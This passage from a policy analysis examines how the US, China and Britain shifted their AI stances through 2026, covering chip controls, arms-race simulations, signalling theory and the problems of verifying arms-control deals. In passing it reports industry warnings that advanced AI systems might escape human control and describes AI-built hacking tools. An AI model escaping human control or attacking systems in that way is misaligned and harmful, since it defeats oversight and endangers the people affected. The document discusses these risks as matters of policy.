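| Chinese use of rented chips | US rule on remote access | At least 3 years | More competitive |

### October 2022 to November 2023

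The first American chip controls came almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have caused them. Jake Sullivan's wish for "as large of a lead as possible" fits the capability gap as an explanation, although he wanted to widen the lead and did not cite any recent change in it. American politics had also been moving in this direction for some time. According to *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter in the 2024 report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Washington had long relied on narrow export controls and occasional investment reviews, until successive administrations and Congress came to see new technologies as central to the rivalry.

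ChatGPT better explains what happened a year later, when Biden's order and the Bletchley declaration both addressed the dangers of very capable models. A sudden advance and fear of losing control explain these documents equally well, because the advance helped cause the fear. China also endorsed the declaration, as one would expect if both countries were afraid. But the declaration set no limits on either country, and the United States had tightened its chip controls only two weeks earlier.

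China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative within days of that tightening, too soon for the initiative to have been written in response. In July 2025, China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization at an annual conference, days after the American AI Action Plan was released. Both proposals may have been responses to earlier American restrictions, but their timing is not evidence that they were.

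### January to July 2025

Domestic politics best explains why the United States dropped the diffusion rule, since the main change was a new president. China had done nothing to justify relaxing the rule, and DeepSeek's R1 was, if anything, a reason to tighten it.

R1 may have helped cause the halt in H20 sales that April. In February, the USCC's vice chair, Randall Schriver, told Axios (2025) that the timing of the news about DeepSeek was "really quite helpful" as the administration looked at tightening export controls. His remark suggests that R1 strengthened the case for tighter controls that officials were already considering.

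Three months later they let the sales resume. The capability gap can't easily explain both decisions, because it hardly changed in between. Trade bargaining and corporate lobbying fit the reversal and its timing equally well. China had begun to require licences for exports of several rare earths in April, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in July that the H20 sales were part of a trade deal over magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump a few days before the company announced that sales would resume.

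A new assessment of the security risk is a less likely reason. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) describes how the decision angered Washington's national security experts, even as the administration published a plan with "Winning the Race" on its cover.

Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged hidden function in the chips. The company denied building one. UTS (2025), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, interprets the summons as a way to pressure Washington in the negotiations while pushing Chinese buyers towards domestic hardware. If China depends less on American chips, the United States has less to bargain with.

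### April to July 2026

Mythos is the clearest case of a new model changing policy. The order that followed about eight weeks later dealt with hacking, the ability that had caused alarm. Trump's worry about American competitiveness delayed the order by less than two weeks. Concern about rivals was also a motive for the ban on foreign users that June. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the administration worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries might misuse American AI.

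There is unusually good evidence that Mythos also worried Chinese officials. Two anonymous sources told Reuters so in early July. In August, Bloomberg reported more details, which InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026) relayed in Ukrainian. Officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary purposes. They were also drafting responses, such as sanctions or putting American developers on a restricted list, in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026), published the same day, contrasts this private fear with China's public support for open AI.

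Anonymous sources can be wrong or have their own aims, but in September a senior official said much the same under his own name. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

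It is harder to show that this fear caused the talks about restricting foreign access to Chinese models. Such restrictions would not protect a Chinese power company from Mythos. Fear of Mythos would more naturally lead China to repair its software or build a similar model. The American ban is a more plausible cause, because China was considering a similar measure and began the talks at about the same time. But Beijing had forced Meta to give up Manus before Washington cut anyone off.

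The capability gap may explain this longer trend better than any single event. A country with poor models has little worth hiding, and as Chinese models improved, Beijing had more reason to stop foreign companies from acquiring the technology. Zhang (2026) writes that Washington had assumed for years that its lead would be large and durable. By April 2026, one estimate in Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* put DeepSeek V4 only three to six months behind its latest American equivalent. But the narrowing gap doesn't easily explain why China still let Moonshot publish the weights of Kimi K3 in July, when the gap was small and officials were already worried about models that could hack.

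K3 provoked an American response. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened unspecified sanctions if developers found that Chinese companies had stolen their intellectual property, and China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" in response. At the end of July, Trump said he had to be careful not to restrict American companies so much that they fell behind China. The narrowing gap thus gave Washington a reason to be harsher towards Chinese companies and more lenient towards its own.

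Leverage over supplies explains less of what happened in this period. Before the Beijing summit in May, Zhang expected the most important bargaining to be over chips, AI models and supply chains. Afterwards, the governments announced a dialogue on AI but no deal that traded chips for something else.

### September to November 2026

If fear of losing control of AI can change policy, it should have done so in September 2026, when staff and leaders of American AI companies were warning that the most advanced systems might escape human control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which would need China's cooperation.

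Neither the US nor the Chinese government agreed to slow down. Trump wanted to preserve the American lead, and an analyst at the research firm Omdia told The News International (*Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

China takes the dangers of AI seriously but ranks them differently. Chen's essay listed six risks, beginning with hostile groups that use AI to spread political rumours. Rao (2026) noted in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing called AI a threat to political, economic and social stability while dismissing those calls. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times columnist likewise thought Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart. The fear of losing control of AI was not new.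 *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) traces it to a Chinese safety framework from 2024, which officials expanded in 2025.

Even so, people close to Chinese policy saw a change. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the news agency AFP that recent incidents had acted as "warning shots" and made AI a higher priority (Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026). A small team in California had just said it had used AI to build a self-spreading program able to compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most important app. In the same report, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said both countries felt more urgency to work together, but added that China worried that others might use "security" to restrict its technology.

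Days later the two governments announced their dialogue and incident channel. The warnings can't have started the dialogue, because Trump and Xi had already agreed to one in May. Bloomberg's sources said China wanted to keep relations good before Xi's visit, so summit diplomacy explains the September announcement about as well as fear does. The incident channel is better evidence of fear, because China's announcement in May did not mention one.

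The competitive measures that followed had different causes. China's draft export controls grew out of the summer's talks. US officials had long known about rented chips, and may have acted in November simply because they had finished the promised replacement for the diffusion rule.

Domestic political pressures conflicted that month. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary first published by Fortune, reports that Nvidia's board dismissed the company's chief, Huang, then reinstated him 11 days later after "input from senior levels of the United States government". Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should return. During those days, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access, although it could reduce Nvidia's sales. The president's support for Huang therefore didn't give Nvidia control over chip policy.

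Members of Congress want to go further. In a joint report on 20 November, committee chairmen compared Chinese open-weight models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and the government later had to pay to remove it. The chairmen want the United States to build its own alternatives, find out where Chinese models are in use, and punish companies that copy American models illicitly. Their report came a day after the chip rule took effect, so it can't have caused the rule, but it could lead to restrictions on models.

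Public opinion is a weaker guide to officials' motives. AFP's reporters found broad support for tight regulation in Shanghai, but they spoke to only a few people on the street. Even a proper poll would measure what the public wants, which may have little to do with why officials acted.

### The call for a "Manhattan Project"

A government can also change its stance in response to something its rival isn't doing, because officials, companies or advisers have exaggerated the threat. Critics accuse the USCC of exaggerating the threat, citing its 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

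The proposal was the first recommendation in that year's report to Congress. USCC asked for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating from the defence secretary, which would put the project's orders ahead of most others. The same report found that the United States led China in AI models, total computing power and advanced chips, and that China was having "mixed success".

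In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the evidence was very thin. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised Palantir's chief executive, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Lovely found that the 793-page report mentioned AGI only a few times, always in calls for the United States to race, and gave no evidence for Helberg's claim. China's 2017 plan aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its target for the industry's size was close to ordinary market forecasts. Lovely also listed technical mistakes, such as a reference to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. USCC also defined AGI inconsistently, both as AI at least as good as people and as AI that surpasses the sharpest people at every task.

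Lovely compared the episode to the missile gap, but did not claim to know that China wasn't racing. A comment added to the article cites the physicist Steve Hsu, who had visited Shanghai and Beijing and found no interest in an AI arms race. People there expected to catch up cheaply once the Americans had shown the way. Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West, so he had little reason to play down its ambitions. His account is only one visitor's impression, though, and it predates R1.

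USCC also argued that some technologies give a lasting advantage to whichever country gets them first, which would be a reason to hurry even if no other country were trying. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios that the United States should expect China to surprise it at any time and shouldn't wait for spies to report that China was ahead. R1's release two months after the report gave his view some support. In May 2025 he said of China's developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025).

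This is a reasonable argument for caution, because a country that waits for proof may get it too late. But Kuiken's assumption isn't evidence that China is racing. If a visible Chinese project proves there is a race and the lack of one proves China is hiding it, nothing could show that Kuiken was wrong. His answer about the danger of losing control of AGI was also weak. He acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one, which would not help if neither could control it.

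The proposal had little visible effect. None of the American measures in the table set up a state project to build AGI, and USCC has since focused more on other subjects. In its 2025 report, it asked for a single agency to handle export controls and sanctions, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, which describes the commission as generally hardline. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to model weights.

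The idea of a race has been more influential than the project. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the idea wins American AI companies government support. OpenAI, for instance, has argued that limits on its use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China, as *Against racing to AGI* notes.

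Companies had a motive to exaggerate the threat, but that doesn't show that they caused the competitive stance. In 2022, before most of this lobbying, Sullivan had already set out the aim of a large lead. Companies also use the rivalry to argue for different policies. AI developers cite China when they want lighter regulation, while supporters of chip sales argue that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology.

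### Simulated races

To study what makes a country change its stance, researchers can ask people to play governments and companies in a game and look for decisions that recur. Games are useful here because no one can test whether Washington would have acted in 2026 without Mythos.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports on more than 30 role-play events with 3 to 70 participants each. Most were loosely structured. A later version had eight roles: the Chinese and American presidents, their defence chiefs, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Tencent and Alphabet. In almost all games, players put everything they could into more advanced AI, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous. They cooperated more easily if they began early or faced a common threat, such as an unsafe system nearing completion or the aftermath of a major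 accident.

The same three researchers then ran a more formal game called Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments and two played technology companies. In each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort without knowing what the others had chosen, and it could keep its choices secret. A facilitator decided the results, often with dice. Several outcomes recurred:

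- When research was public, the companies almost always raced.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and players often broke it in secret.
- Governments usually reacted to problems after they had appeared.
- When a Republican president replaced a Democrat, trust and existing agreements usually suffered.
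- In about a third of the more recent games, computing power was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan.
- No team ever delayed its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

Some of this resembles the real events. A new American president dropped existing policy in 2025, and safety warnings did not slow either country in 2026. But the games are weak evidence of how real governments behave.

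Some of the results came from the games' rules. The designers made companies get ahead of governments unless the governments acted early, and they scheduled a US election every two turns. The games also ended after a few hours, so a player who broke an agreement near the end had little time to face the consequences, which a real government would have to live with.

Another problem is that the players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, and many worked on AI or were training to. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, though eight were fully online. The facilitators' report that China acted more consistently than the United States therefore describes how mostly Western players imagine China.

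The facilitators also designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the study. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. Much of the evidence therefore comes from their memory.

Role-play has some record of success. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out the two sides of a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than experts who only tried to imagine what each side would do. Nobody has yet checked role-play predictions about AI against real decisions. The facilitators want other teams to run such games in other parts of the world, and games with Chinese officials in the Chinese roles would be a better guide to how Beijing might respond.

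## Which signs show where a country stands?

The most reliable signs of where a country stands on AI are acts that a government with other intentions would avoid because it would lose too much by them. Most of the signs available to analysts are weaker, because they arrive months late or show what companies are doing rather than what the government wants.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. A government that is secretly rushing to build superintelligence can say it favours cooperation as easily as one that means it, so a rival learns little from the words. A *costly signal* is an act that shows intent because a country with other intentions would have to give up too much to do it.

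In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI and distinguishes four kinds of signal:

| Kind | When the country pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Promising in public to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building large test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Bit by bit in the future | Keeping account of the AI chips in data centres |
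| Reducible costs | At the start, though it can earn some of the money back | Investing in models whose workings people can follow |

CSET defines a costly signal as one that makes the sender lose something if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands best, because a country bears a sunk cost whether or not it keeps its word. The political scientist Kai Quek added two more kinds, installment costs and reducible costs, and tested all four in experiments. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) reports that each kind could make a sender more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low.

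A country can also send a signal by accident, when foreigners mistake a company's commercial activity for government policy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind that played the board game Go better than any human. Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

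A true signal can go out of date, too. Patell and Guest point out that in the standard models a government's intentions never change, though new officials often bring new ones. The AI diffusion rule would have cost American chip companies a lot, so it was a serious signal of what the Biden administration wanted. But it was not a signal of what the Trump administration wanted, and that administration dropped the rule within four months.

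A state can sometimes signal high resolve by not taking a costly action. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models a state that decides in advance how it will communicate with an adversary. If the state is unlikely to be highly resolved, it spends money only when its resolve is high. If it probably is highly resolved, it can save money by spending only in the rarer case when its resolve is low. An adversary who knows this arrangement then takes the lack of spending as a sign of high resolve. Governments seldom publish such arrangements, so an outside analyst could easily draw the opposite conclusion.

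### What governments write

Official plans and speeches show what leaders want their officials to work on, but they take months to draft, and China's main plan comes out only every five years. The share of time leaders spend on a subject can reveal more than the wording of these documents. The Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership, held about 70 study sessions from 2012 to early 2022. Only three dealt with a specific technology, and one of those was on AI. The Politburo held another session on AI in April 2025.

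Readers of official texts tend to find what they expect. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, says in DigiChina's *Forum* on the new Five-Year Plan that foreigners usually look for subsidies and overlook how much of it is about regulation. Chinese readers of American texts can make similar mistakes. An article in China-US Focus describes a 2019 order by Trump as reinforcing American leadership "in the AGI domain", although the order's title is only about artificial intelligence.

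Export and investment rules are better evidence of where a country stands than plans are, because they cost its own companies sales and show what the government is prepared to deny to others. The latest American rule requires chip licences for five more countries, and China's draft list covers 23 AI technologies. But a rule may reflect what officials wanted when they began writing it rather than what they want now, and the American rule on rented chips came at least three years after the problem arose. A strict rule is also weak evidence if officials grant most licences or trade the rule away in the next round of tariff talks.

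### Papers, models and people

Scientific papers show what researchers work on and with whom. They describe work that is months or years old, so joint papers can keep appearing long after two governments have fallen out. The many joint papers by American and Chinese researchers are therefore better evidence about the researchers than about either government. A sudden lack of papers can be more informative, as it was for the Soviet physicist who noticed in 1942 that American work on fission had disappeared from the journals. But papers can also disappear because a company has hired the researchers and wants to keep its methods from competitors. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* calls trust-based agreements on AI "sterile" without open access to papers.

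Open-weight releases are a much faster sign, because anyone can download the model the same day and check that it is real. China's many strong releases show that its companies wanted to publish and that Beijing let them. They don't show what the companies kept back, since outsiders can't tell whether a published model is a company's best.

Limits on travel and hiring are the most direct sign that a government wants to protect what its experts know. They are also the hardest to confirm, since officials can give such instructions in person and the news comes out later through anonymous sources. There is no public count of the people covered by China's travel curbs. The motive can also be unclear, because a government may fear that its experts will be arrested abroad or hired by a foreign company. Recruitment is easier to follow. CSET found that the state-backed Beijing Institute for General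 Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) had hired about 30 leading scientists educated at American and British universities.

### Money, machines and votes

Budgets are an early sign, because companies announce spending before they spend it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). That spending reflects corporate ambition, while military contracts are better evidence of where the state stands. The contracts are far smaller. Patell and Guest mention Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. However, published military budgets leave out secret programmes, which rivals most want to know about.

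Compute shows what a country could build. A large data centre takes a long time to build, so anyone able to detect it gets some warning before training starts. But a national total of chips doesn't show whether they are in one place or a hundred, or what they are for. A count by location also credits Malaysia with the chips that a Chinese developer rents there.

Votes on treaties and resolutions are public and exact, but they don't always show what a country thinks of the subject. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The 57 countries that voted against it did not necessarily oppose international rules for AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure, and that the European Union thought the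 text would prejudge a separate UN process. At the same session, the United States refused to support a text on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran.

An outcome reveals even less about where each country stands when countries decide by consensus. UN-backed talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep talking for two more years. Any one of the 128 member countries could have blocked a stronger agreement, so the others did not have to reveal their positions. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a digest of a Guardian report, adds that Britain, France and Germany also resisted binding rules. A single country can't block a text in the General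 Assembly, where a large majority supported a resolution on the same subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

### A watchboard for Chinese AI

Analysts could follow many of these signs at once instead of waiting for a journalist to find one. In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues proposed a "watchboard" that would search public Chinese sources for steps towards general AI and alert analysts to them. They wanted it partly to prevent a repeat of the missile gap. They noted that China had long monitored the United States in the same way, through a network that dates from 1958 and employs about 100,000 people.

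The prototype began with a list of about 30 Chinese organisations. The team added speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, and people who had written relevant articles in Chinese journals. Software then searched for English and Chinese keywords in this database, in a large collection of scholarly papers, and on the web and news services. People who read Chinese checked the results.

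The keywords came from two lists of indicators. One covers general activity, such as bigger budgets, concentrations of chips, suspicious government purchases, hacks of technology companies and the "disappearance" of well-known researchers. The other covers research topics, including AI control, brain implants and copying whole brains in software.

Hannas and colleagues reported one success and one failure. The success was Xiamen University, which an earlier worldwide survey had dropped from its inventory of AGI projects. Searches in 2021 found a new AI institute there with ties to all four of China's largest AI companies, including 93 papers written with Tencent. The searches did not find an active AGI programme, but the team called that "likely a distinction without a difference". If such a result counts as a success, this kind of search will find AGI programmes almost anywhere.

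The team failed to notice that a school at Wuhan University had published 1,249 AI papers in 2020, the second-highest total in China. They saw that two researchers in the city had received grants of $10.2 million and $2.8 million, when the average for such projects was under $120,000, but dismissed this as an outlier. They also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre there in May 2021. In this case the evidence was public, but no one was looking at it together.

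A more basic weakness of the watchboard is that signs such as bigger budgets and faster chips turn up in any country with a growing AI industry. Hannas and colleagues don't estimate how often each indicator appears where there is no push towards general AI, so an analyst can't tell how much a hit should count. They also say that their study doesn't compare China's abilities with those of other countries. They asked for a permanent team of about 11 people, but the follow-up study was still, in its own words, a "one-shot" effort in search of a sponsor.

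### Why rankings don't answer the question

Published rankings of countries in AI usually measure strength by adding up things like leading models, papers, investment and chips. A country gets the same score for its chips whether it shares them with allies, refuses to sell them or uses them for a secret project. Secrecy can even lower a country's score, because a model nobody outside the laboratory knows about adds nothing to it.

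Scores on standard tests are not always a good guide to a country's strength in AI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* observes that the lead on these tests can change every month and gives no lasting advantage. Participants in a discussion held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought the tests were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of AI research, work alone for long periods or change a military outcome.

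### How much should a sign change an estimate?

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has begun a crash programme to build AGI, and then the country's leading researchers stop publishing. Suppose also that this happens in 60% of countries with such a programme and 30% of those without. Out of 1,000 countries in the same position, 200 would have a programme, and researchers would stop publishing in 120 of them. Researchers would also stop publishing in 240 of the 800 countries without a programme. The chance that the country has a programme therefore rises to 120 out of 360, or 33%.

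Next, the analyst learns that the government has bought an unusual number of chips. Suppose this has a separate cause from the earlier sign, and happens in 60% of countries with a programme and 20% of those without. That leaves 72 countries with a programme and 48 without, so the chance that this country has one rises to 60%.

Now suppose the second sign is a travel ban, imposed by the same government order that stopped the publications. The order may have been about spies. Every country that shows the first sign then also shows the second, so the numbers stay at 120 and 240 and the chance stays at 33%. An analyst who treated the ban as separate evidence would report 60%, almost twice the correct figure. The same mistake is easy to make with news reports. The Reuters and Financial Times stories about Chinese limits on AI exports count as two signs only if different people talked to the two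 newspapers.

A missing sign is also evidence. If the researchers had kept publishing, only 80 countries with a programme and 560 without one would match this behaviour, and the chance that the country has a programme would fall from 20% to 12.5%. An analyst who raises the estimate when an expected sign appears should therefore lower it when the sign is absent.

The starting estimate matters as much as the signs. Two people can agree about the same two independent signs and still disagree about the country, because someone who began at 5% ends at 24%, while someone who began at 50% ends at 86%.

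### Is China racing to AGI?

The dispute over China's aims has something of this character. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* calls AGI a top priority of the Communist Party. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate in early 2025 between a Believer, who thinks China is racing, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. Later that year, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China was not racing. They read much of the same evidence differently:

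| Evidence | China is racing | China is doing something else |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 AI plan | It made general intelligence a research goal (Jamestown Foundation) | Early policy favoured surveillance, self-driving cars and automation (Skeptic) |
| The Politburo's call in 2023 to develop 通用人工智能 | Leaders meant human-level AI (Believer) | The phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI" (Skeptic) |
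| The "AI+" policy | It tied AGI to national targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035 (Jamestown Foundation) | It spreads existing AI through the economy (The Wire China) |
| The Bank of China's one trillion yuan | The state is committed (Believer) | It comes to $28 billion a year, spread over chips, robots and new materials (Skeptic) |
| No giant clusters of chips | American export controls prevent them (Believer) | China has enough chips but has scattered them (Skeptic) |

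The Skeptic makes the better case about the wording. A few months after the Politburo used the phrase, the party newspaper People's Daily explained it as AI that can do several kinds of task, in contrast to specialised AI. The Jamestown Foundation tends to treat any mention of general models as a mention of AGI, but none of the passages it quotes from the "AI+" plan of August 2025 contains the term AGI. Jamestown also says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term, although it had already quoted the term from the 2017 plan.

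The Jamestown Foundation reports that Beijing, Anhui and Inner Mongolia all launched AGI plans or competitions in 2023. These followed the Politburo's statement that spring, and Chinese local governments commonly copy the leadership's language, so the statement and the three local efforts should probably count as one sign. According to the Skeptic, the details were mostly about uses such as healthcare and city management. When the industry ministry invited bids for AGI projects, it asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips and listed AGI alongside the metaverse.

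In ChinaTalk's debate over whether China is pursuing AGI, the Believer's best evidence comes from companies. DeepSeek's founder has said "our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive calls it the company's ultimate goal. Alibaba has promised about $52 billion for cloud and AI equipment over three years. That much money suggests Alibaba is serious, though Amazon alone spent $78 billion in 2024, and one company's spending doesn't show what the country intends. ChinaTalk concluded that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government, and that "China" is too varied to have a single aim.

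BIGAI is harder for the sceptics to explain. It has state backing and openly aims at AGI, and its director has told senior officials that the project matters as much as "two bombs, one satellite", China's programme to build nuclear weapons and a satellite. The director needs funding, which is a strong incentive to make that claim. BIGAI chose not to build very large language models and is trying to reach AGI through research on the brain, an approach that needs less data. American Affairs describes another Chinese school of thought that expects AGI to come from robots that learn in the physical world. If either approach worked, a lack of giant chip clusters would be poor evidence that China wasn't trying to build AGI.

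Most specialists side with the Skeptic. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, which presents an article from the Chinese military's newspaper, describes this as the prevailing expert view. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since these experts rely heavily on the same few documents, most often the "AI+" plan.

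*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, falls between the two camps. It considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of them. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. This seems the best reading of the evidence. China is plainly competing in AI, and some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but there is little sign of a state-run crash programme.

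ChinaTalk is one of the few participants in this dispute to have said in advance what would change its mind. It would look for the government or major investors to start concentrating resources radically while changing their public tone. China's measures in 2026 instead restricted which technology and people could leave the country. A government might do this to protect a valuable industry whether or not it was racing to AGI. CNAS recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best models, but warns that AGI may not arrive as a distinct, observable event.

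### Where three countries stood in December 2026

The table below applies these signs to the United States, China and Britain. The confidence level in brackets refers to how well each sign reflects the government's present stance. Confidence is high where a government has acted openly and given something up to do so, medium where the sign is indirect or has more than one likely explanation, and low where the sign is old or mostly reflects companies' choices.

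| Sign | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official texts | Competitive: promises to win a "race" (medium) | Mixed: promotes both openness and security (medium) | Mixed: supports safety work but rejected the Paris statement (medium) |
| Export and investment rules | Competitive: limits chips and rented computing, with exceptions (high) | Competitive and secretive: blocked the Manus sale and drafted new controls (high) | No clear sign |
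| Papers | Cooperative: many joint papers with China (low) | Cooperative: many joint papers with the United States (low) | Mixed: announces test results but withholds attack methods (medium) |
| Open-weight releases | Secretive: leading companies keep their best models closed (low) | Cooperative and competitive: companies publish strong models with state approval (medium) | No clear sign |
| Travel and hiring | Secretive: cut off AI developers' foreign staff from two models for under three weeks (low) | Secretive: restricts travel by top AI staff (medium) | Competitive: courts foreign talent (medium) |
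| Budgets and military contracts | Competitive: huge company spending and some Pentagon contracts (medium) | Competitive: large state credit, thinly spread (medium) | Competitive: seeks foreign investment (low) |
| Compute | About 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers: strength, not stance | About 15%: strength, not stance | Part of the 10% left for all other countries |
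| Votes and declarations | Opposes a UN role but signs some voluntary texts (high) | Supports a UN role but not the latest text on military AI (medium) | Signs voluntary texts selectively and reportedly resists binding weapons rules (medium) |
| Overall | Mainly competitive, increasingly secretive, with narrow cooperation (high) | Competitive, with open models but tighter control of people and technology (medium) | Cooperative on testing, mildly competitive on investment (medium) |

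## What would make a promise of restraint believable?

A country can believe a rival's promise to hold back on AI if it expects to catch cheating early enough to respond. Inspectors, informants and spies could help detect cheating today. Technical checks that would let a country prove what its chips are doing without revealing its secrets are still years away, so some researchers are looking for ways to live safely alongside a rival that nobody can check.

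### Why countries refuse inspection

In a trust dilemma, each country holds back if it expects the other to do the same, so inspections could help by showing each country that the other is holding back. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why countries so often refuse them. An inspector who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. A deal has to give the inspecting country enough access to reassure it without giving it a large military advantage, and often no level of access does both.

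Their model compares what a country gains by secretly breaking a deal with what it loses if its rival finds out. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, a deal without inspections can hold when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ (lambda) is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ (tau) is the chance that the rival notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k is what the attempt costs. S is what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the cheating country is if it succeeds than if its rival catches and punishes it.

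Suppose, with invented figures, that λ is 10% a year, k is 1 and S is 10. If G is 50, the deal holds when the rival has at least a one-in-three chance of noticing cheating each year. If G is 120, even certain detection at the end of the year is too late, because the cheating may already have succeeded. But if the rival checks ten times a year, each check needs only about a 10% chance of catching an attempt. Anyone who expects the first superintelligence to be decisive will put G very high, and an AI agreement could then survive only with very quick detection.

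Inspections raise τ, but they can also weaken the country that admits them. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq wasn't protecting hidden weapons, but its obstruction left other governments unsure, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

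According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make a rare arms control agreement possible. In the simulated AI races run by Gruetzemacher and his colleagues, however, a change of American president usually damaged agreements.

### Is AI harder to inspect than nuclear power?

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector checking a limit on a large AI model might need to see its code, its training data and how the country uses it. That would expose both military systems and trade secrets.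 Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, at least for large general-purpose models.

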